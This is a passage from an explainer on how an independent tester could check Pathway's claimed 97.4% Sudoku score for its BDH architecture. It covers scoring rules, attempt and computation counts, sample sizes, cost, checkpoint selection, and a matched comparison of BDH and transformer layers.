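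Pathway could publish a hash of each standard form, which would allow both checks without revealing its training data. The tester would still have to trust that the list of hashes was complete.

### Running the system and counting the answers

Pathway could let the tester send puzzles over the internet, or it could install the system on the tester's computer. Remote access protects Pathway's trade secrets, and outside evaluators have already checked BDH-CQ without seeing its weights. But a remote tester can't tell how many attempts the system makes or whether a search program helps it. If the system runs on the tester's computer with no internet connection, the tester can count how often the network runs and time each puzzle. In both cases, Pathway should fix all settings in advance and state the hardware.

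The tester shouldn't send any solutions back during the test. If the system does clearly better on the second half of a shuffled list of puzzles than on the first, it's probably learning as it goes.

An answer should count only if all 81 cells are right, including the clues. The results should list unanswered puzzles separately, because leaving them out can inflate the score. For example, a system that receives 1,000 puzzles, solves 900, gets 24 wrong and leaves 76 unanswered has solved 90% of the puzzles, but 97.4% of those it answered.

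A system can score much higher with several attempts than with one, so the tester should report how many it made. The headline figure in *SudokuDiT-Extreme-1k*, for example, relies on 64 attempts and a program that checks the answers.

The number of attempts alone is a poor measure of computation, though. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports tests with 15 separately trained networks. Accepting the first answer from any of them took only 1% more computation than using one network, because the first network usually answered. Waiting for two networks to give the same answer doubled the computation, and a majority vote multiplied it by 15. Matching answers could still be wrong, as two or three networks returned the same wrong grid on three of the test puzzles. The tester should therefore record the total computation for each puzzle and publish the first-attempt score next to the final one.

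### How many puzzles are enough

For a single score, 1,000 puzzles are often enough. At 97.4%, the sampling error of about 0.5 points gives a 95% margin of about one point either way (1.96 × 0.5). Comparing two systems can take more. To detect a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each system needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

puzzles. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

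| System to compare with BDH's 97.4% | Its score | Puzzles needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | About 22 |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 99.8% | About 370 |
| Sotaku v2 | 98.96% | About 1,150 |
| Dillon's TRM with eight altered versions | 97.3% | About 405,000 |

The formula is rough for very small samples, so 50 puzzles would be safer for GPT-6 Astra. The last row shows that even the whole public test set is barely large enough to distinguish BDH from its closest rival in March. Testing both systems on the same puzzles helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, because their results can then be compared puzzle by puzzle.

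The models differ greatly in how much they cost to test. GPT-6 Astra costs $1.42 per puzzle, so testing it would cost $71 for 50 puzzles and about $600,000 for all 422,786. LDT trains in 13 minutes on one B200, a recent Nvidia processor, and at 0.042 seconds per puzzle it can run the whole test set in about five hours.

The tester also needs a rule for when to stop, because stopping as soon as the score looks good would bias the result. The LDT researchers stopped many of their tests after 100 failures, or earlier if the margin of error had shrunk to 0.1 points. They calculated that margin in a way that accounts for repeated checking. A system with BDH's score would reach 100 failures after about 3,850 puzzles.

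### Adding language models to the test

A test that includes language models also needs rules for token limits and provider errors. When many attempts end exactly at the token limit, as 14 of Opus 5.5's 50 did, the tester should raise the limit if the budget allows.

Excluding provider errors measures the model more accurately than counting them as failures, but it may inflate the score if long calls on hard puzzles are more likely to be cut off. A reasonable compromise is to allow a fixed number of retries and publish the score both with and without the remaining errors.

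### Starting from the public code

A tester without access to Pathway's system would have to start from its public code. Pathway states on the code's page, *BDH (Dragon Hatchling)*, that the Sudoku result comes from an internal implementation. The public code contains only the baseline version from the 2025 paper and "does not reproduce the 97.4% benchmark result out of the box". Its sample program trains a language model on a small collection of Shakespeare.

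To turn the public version of BDH into a Sudoku solver, the tester would have to let each cell receive information from the whole grid, add repeated rounds, and have the network choose a digit for every cell. Scoring the draft after each round of training would probably also help. The tester would be guessing what Pathway did, so a low score might only mean that the guesses were wrong. A high score would be more informative, because it would show that a public version of BDH can solve these puzzles with known training data.

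Nobody appears to have published an independent attempt to reproduce the Sudoku score. In *The Dragon Hatchling (BDH)*, the developer krychu shares an educational version of the architecture and applies it to finding paths on a grid. In August 2026, the website Codesota reported training a BDH model with 25 million parameters on Polish text. Its prediction error fell from 5.6, about what random guessing among 256 possible bytes would give, to 1.41. This shows that the architecture can be trained outside Pathway, but neither project tests Sudoku.

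A Sudoku network that guesses evenly among the nine digits has a cross-entropy loss of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 per blank cell. If the loss stays there during training, the network isn't learning, and the tester can check the code for bugs by trying puzzles with only one blank.

### Training and choosing a network

Pathway hasn't disclosed how many training puzzles it used, so the tester should try training on both 1,000 puzzles, the number most published networks used, and the full 3.8 million.

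With only 1,000 training puzzles, the main danger is memorisation, which shows up as a near-perfect score on those puzzles and a poor one on others. Training on altered copies of the puzzles helps prevent it. Without them, the SudokuDiT network's score fell to 0.1%. LDT still solved 96.5%, but only because the program relabelled and turned the grid during the test. With that switched off too, the score fell to 31.6%. The same network trained on the full set without altered copies solved 99.994%.

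Researchers usually save many copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and then choose one. Choosing the one that does best on the test set tends to overstate accuracy, because its score is partly luck. This is especially tempting when training is unstable, and the LDT researchers disclosed that they did it for all the networks in their maze comparison. If 20 copies all had a true accuracy of 97.4% and their errors on 1,000 puzzles were independent, the best would score about 98.3%. The real effect is usually smaller because copies of one network tend to fail on the same puzzles.

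Helbling and colleagues used a safer method. They chose checkpoints on a separate validation set, scored them on 1,000 test puzzles, and repeated the training three times. They also warn against counting a puzzle as solved at the first step where the draft matches the answer key, since a real user wouldn't have the key. A program that checks the Sudoku rules could replace the key, but it should then count as part of the system.

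### Comparing BDH layers with transformer layers

The most valuable test of BDH would train two networks that differ only in their layers. Earlier comparisons come close. Wang and colleagues replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the training setup. The transformer solved no puzzles after training on 1,000 and 16.9% after training on the full set. However, it ran its layers only once, so the change removed the repetition along with HRM's design. Deng and colleagues built all their networks from the same transformer layer and trained them for the same number of passes through the data, so their comparison can show the effects of other differences but not of the layer.

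The sizes can match exactly. A standard transformer layer that uses *w* numbers per cell has about 12*w*² parameters, and a BDH layer with *n* neurons and messages of *d* numbers has 3*nd*. One possible pair is:

| | BDH layer | Transformer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | *n* = 2,048, *d* = 128 | *w* = 256 |
| Main parameters | 3 × 2,048 × 128 = 786,432 | 12 × 256² = 786,432 |
| Multiplications per cell each time the layer runs | About 963,000 | About 828,000 |
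| Times cells exchange information | Once | Once |

Each network would run its single layer 64 times, the same number of layers that LDT passes through. BDH needs about 16% more multiplications per run than the transformer, counting those for attention across all 81 cells. One version of the test should therefore give the transformer about 16% more training steps, and another should give both networks the same number.

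Both networks should train on the same puzzles and altered copies, receive the original puzzle again at every step, and make one attempt per test puzzle. The training settings are harder to equalise. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* used HRM's settings for every network, which is simple but may favour HRM. Tuning each network's settings separately, with the same number of trial runs, would be fairer.

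The tester should first check the setup by reproducing a published result, such as Sotaku v2's 98.96%. Training each design five times on each of the two training sets would take 20 runs. If each run took as long as Sotaku v2's estimated 4.1 hours, the experiment would need about 82 hours on one B200, which a university group could manage.

If BDH consistently beat the transformer by several points, especially with 1,000 training puzzles, that would be good evidence for Pathway's explanation. If the two scored about the same, repetition and training would explain the result better. A win for the transformer would count against the public version of BDH, though Pathway's internal version could still be better. If both solved nearly every puzzle with the full training set, only the 1,000-puzzle set could show a difference between them.

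### What Pathway would need to publish

Pathway could settle most of these questions itself, without releasing the model:

| What to publish | Doubt it would remove |
|---|---|
| The 250,000 test puzzles and their sources | Whether they are easier or harder than the public test set |
| The system's answer to each puzzle | Whether 97.4% means complete grids and includes unanswered puzzles |
| The number of training puzzles, with hashes of their standard forms | Whether BDH learned from few examples, and whether test puzzles leaked |
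| Parameter count, number of rounds and stopping rule | Whether BDH needs more computation than networks with similar scores |
| Attempts per puzzle, and any program that checks or ranks answers | Whether voting or search produced part of the score |
| Results of all training runs, and how Pathway chose the checkpoint | Whether 97.4% is typical or the best of many tries |
| Hardware, time and cost per puzzle, for BDH and for a named language model | What "10x lower" cost means |
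| Scores with transformer layers in place of BDH layers | Whether the brain-inspired design helps |
| A report from an outside tester with no stake in the company | Whether the published figures are accurate |
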